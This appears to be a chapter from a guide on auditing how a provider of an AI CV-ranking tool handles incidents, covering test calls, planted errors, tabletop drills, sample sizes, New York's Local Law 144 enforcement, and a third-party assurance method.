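The auditor picks a random time, perhaps ten past three on a Sunday morning, and calls the duty engineer on the number printed in the plan. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the auditor calls the next person, as the caller would under the plan. The auditor asks whoever answers what they may stop without permission, then has them switch off the ranking in the test copy. This test can reveal an expired password or an engineer who believes he needs the head of product's approval.

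One answered test call is weak evidence that an engineer answers reliably. An engineer who answers 70% of calls would answer three in a row about one time in three, and ten in a row about one time in 35. Making ten test calls at night would be unreasonable, so the auditor can combine two or three test calls with the phone records from real alarms.

#### Planting known errors

The oversight specification already includes one planted CV each evening. After a few weeks, the overseer may learn to search for that one CV and relax once she has found it. The auditor can vary the number, planting none on some evenings and three on others. The auditor should also mix in some correct but surprising decisions, to count how often the overseer wrongly overrides them.

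The specification calls for a closer look when the overseer misses more than five of about 20 planted CVs in a month. An overseer who catches 60% of planted CVs in the long run would still pass about one month in eight, and one who catches 80% would fail about one month in five. The auditor should therefore examine several months together before judging an individual overseer.

Planted CVs must belong to invented people, and somebody has to remove them before recruiters send invitations. Otherwise, an invented applicant could take an interview place from a real one.

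### Practice exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play by In-Q-Tel in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool that others are using to judge whether a video is real, and the video could have grave geopolitical consequences. As in the CV case, nobody has attacked the system, and the group must decide what to do while the cause is unclear.

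In a similar hour for the CV product, the leader could reveal one event at a time from a script that no one else has seen.

| Minute | What the leader announces | What the group has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two employers each forward one complaint about age | Whether to investigate before a third complaint sets off the trigger |
| 10 | This evening's age count is 11 | Who holds the e-mails |
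| 20 | The incident commander doesn't answer her phone | Who takes command, and when |
| 30 | The supplier has retired the old model | What to do instead of a full rollback |
| 40 | One employer sent its rejections last night | Whether the severity level changes, and whom to tell |
| 50 | An authority asks for the logs | Who sends them, and whether anyone has changed them |

An observer writes down each decision, who made it and how long it took. It helps to have the real duty engineer and overseer in the room, because managers may describe a procedure that those two have never seen.

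Brennen also lists nine topics that a response policy should address, and an auditor can use the list as a quick test of design. The topics include who makes decisions during an incident, how to reproduce and verify it, how to keep a chain of custody for affected systems and data, and who will revise the policy. The one-page CV plan covers most of the nine but has no custody instructions and names nobody to revise it. Another topic is when to watch a system and when to intervene. In the CV case, watching for another day might make the cause clearer but would expose 200 more older applicants to unfair rankings.

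In-Q-Tel's slides don't report whether organisations respond better after doing a tabletop exercise. The exercise tests decisions and handovers, but participants can agree to roll back without discovering that the rollback would fail. The provider therefore also needs the timed rollback, which tests the equipment. The auditor should ask for the list of problems from the previous exercise and check whether anyone fixed them.

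### How many cases to check

Auditors rarely have time to examine every case, so they check a sample. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the overseer's evening check fails. She counts an evening as a failure if nobody recorded the age count before the e-mails went out, or if the e-mails went out despite a count of 12 or fewer. She picks 59 evenings at random and finds no failures.

If the check failed on 5% of evenings, each evening would have a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance of 59 good evenings in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. After 59 good evenings, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 evenings the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high, so 59 is the smallest sample that works.

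| To support a failure rate below | Sample needed with no failures | Sample needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If the auditor finds one failure among the 59, she can support only a rate below about 8%. She can't keep adding evenings until the result looks better, because the calculation assumes that she fixed the sample size in advance. It also makes several other assumptions:

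- She chose the evenings at random from a complete list.
- Failures are independent, so one bad evening doesn't make the next more likely.
- The failure rate stayed the same throughout the period.
- She recognised every failure in the sample.
- The list is much longer than the sample.

The last assumption matters least. With 250 working evenings in a year, a sample of about 50 would be enough, so 59 is slightly cautious. Independence matters more. If the overseer's deputy never learned to do the count, all the failures could fall in the two weeks when the overseer was on holiday. Checking 59 applications from a single evening would be worse, because they all went through the same version of the product and the same check.

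A random sample can also miss a short fault. If the ranking was unfair on five of the year's 250 evenings, a sample of 59 would miss all five about one time in four. The auditor should therefore add every evening after a change of model or prompt, and every evening with an alarm. She should report these separately, since including them in the random sample would distort the estimated rate.

A good result can still be compatible with a lot of harm. At a failure rate just below 5%, the employer would send 10,800 rejections without a working check over about 12 evenings a year. For a control that protects so many people, the employer might want a limit of 1%. It could also have software check the time stamps for every evening, so that part of the test would not need sampling.

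### New York City's quiet complaint line

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year, to publish a summary of the audit and to notify candidates. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 information line went to the wrong place.

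On paper, the city had a law, a department to enforce it and a number for the public to call. The small number of complaints did not show that employers were complying, because many others might never have arrived. An auditor of the CV product should check for the same problem by sending a test complaint from an invented applicant and seeing whether it reaches the overseer.

The law's bias audits can also miss age bias, because the city's rules require comparisons by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age. The faulty CV update could pass one of these audits even though almost nobody over 50 reached the top 100. An employer buying a product that has passed a bias audit should ask which groups the auditor compared and which version of the product they tested.

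### A third-party method and its early tests

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method for outsiders to assess both how a company builds and runs an AI system and what the system produces. They call this "assurance" and use "audit" for a narrower check of results, usually after release.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects. A responsibility matrix shows which stages of the work to ask each group about, from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after release. The assessor interviews them, collects data, code and documents, and rates the process and the outcomes separately. A report then gives recommendations, and the next assessment can check whether the company followed them.

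The ratings have four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Applied to the CV provider's response plan, they might look like this:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Nobody has written a plan | Staff can't stop the product |
| Basic | A plan exists, but nobody has practised it | Staff can stop the product, but miss the plan's time limits |
| Intermediate | Staff practise once a year, in office hours | Staff meet the limits in most drills |
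| Industry-leading | Staff practise after major changes and at night, and fix what goes wrong | Staff meet the limits in every drill |

Rating the process and outcome columns separately is useful here because a provider could have a carefully written, regularly revised plan and still take nine hours to roll back. That provider would rate high on process and low on outcome.

The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. The second means the system falls short of basic industry expectations, the third means it meets them but shows no evidence of best practice, and the highest means it meets best practice too. Because poor access has its own grade, a company can't hide a weakness by withholding its logs. But the method weighs the categories within each stage equally, even though a missing off switch matters far more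 than most other gaps for the CV product, so a buyer should read the individual ratings as well as the overall grade.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had retired without ever deploying, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. The document tool came out of pressure from the business to show that it was doing something with AI. One intended user of the housing tool wanted concrete information on its effects but had no way to get it.

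Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most thought the method was comprehensive and that professionals could learn it easily. Some warned that assessors might judge the same system differently. Several suggested changes, such as adding a role for integrators, for companies that build on someone else's model, as the CV provider does.

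These tests provide little evidence on incident response, although they show that the interviews can uncover real problems. In the two trials, the researchers did not collect data, performance results or documents, so they mainly tested the half of the method that relies on what people say. They also included no one from the affected communities and did not follow a company over time to see whether it improved. They describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies. Part of the funding came through a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

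Outsiders can learn more when a company lets them test a safeguard directly. METR did this in its October 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, and found gaps.

Companies may not want that much scrutiny. One of the six experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. An employer has some leverage before it signs a contract with the CV provider, and could ask for the right to send an auditor once a year and after every critical incident. The auditor would get access to the logs, a test copy of the product and the duty engineer's phone number.
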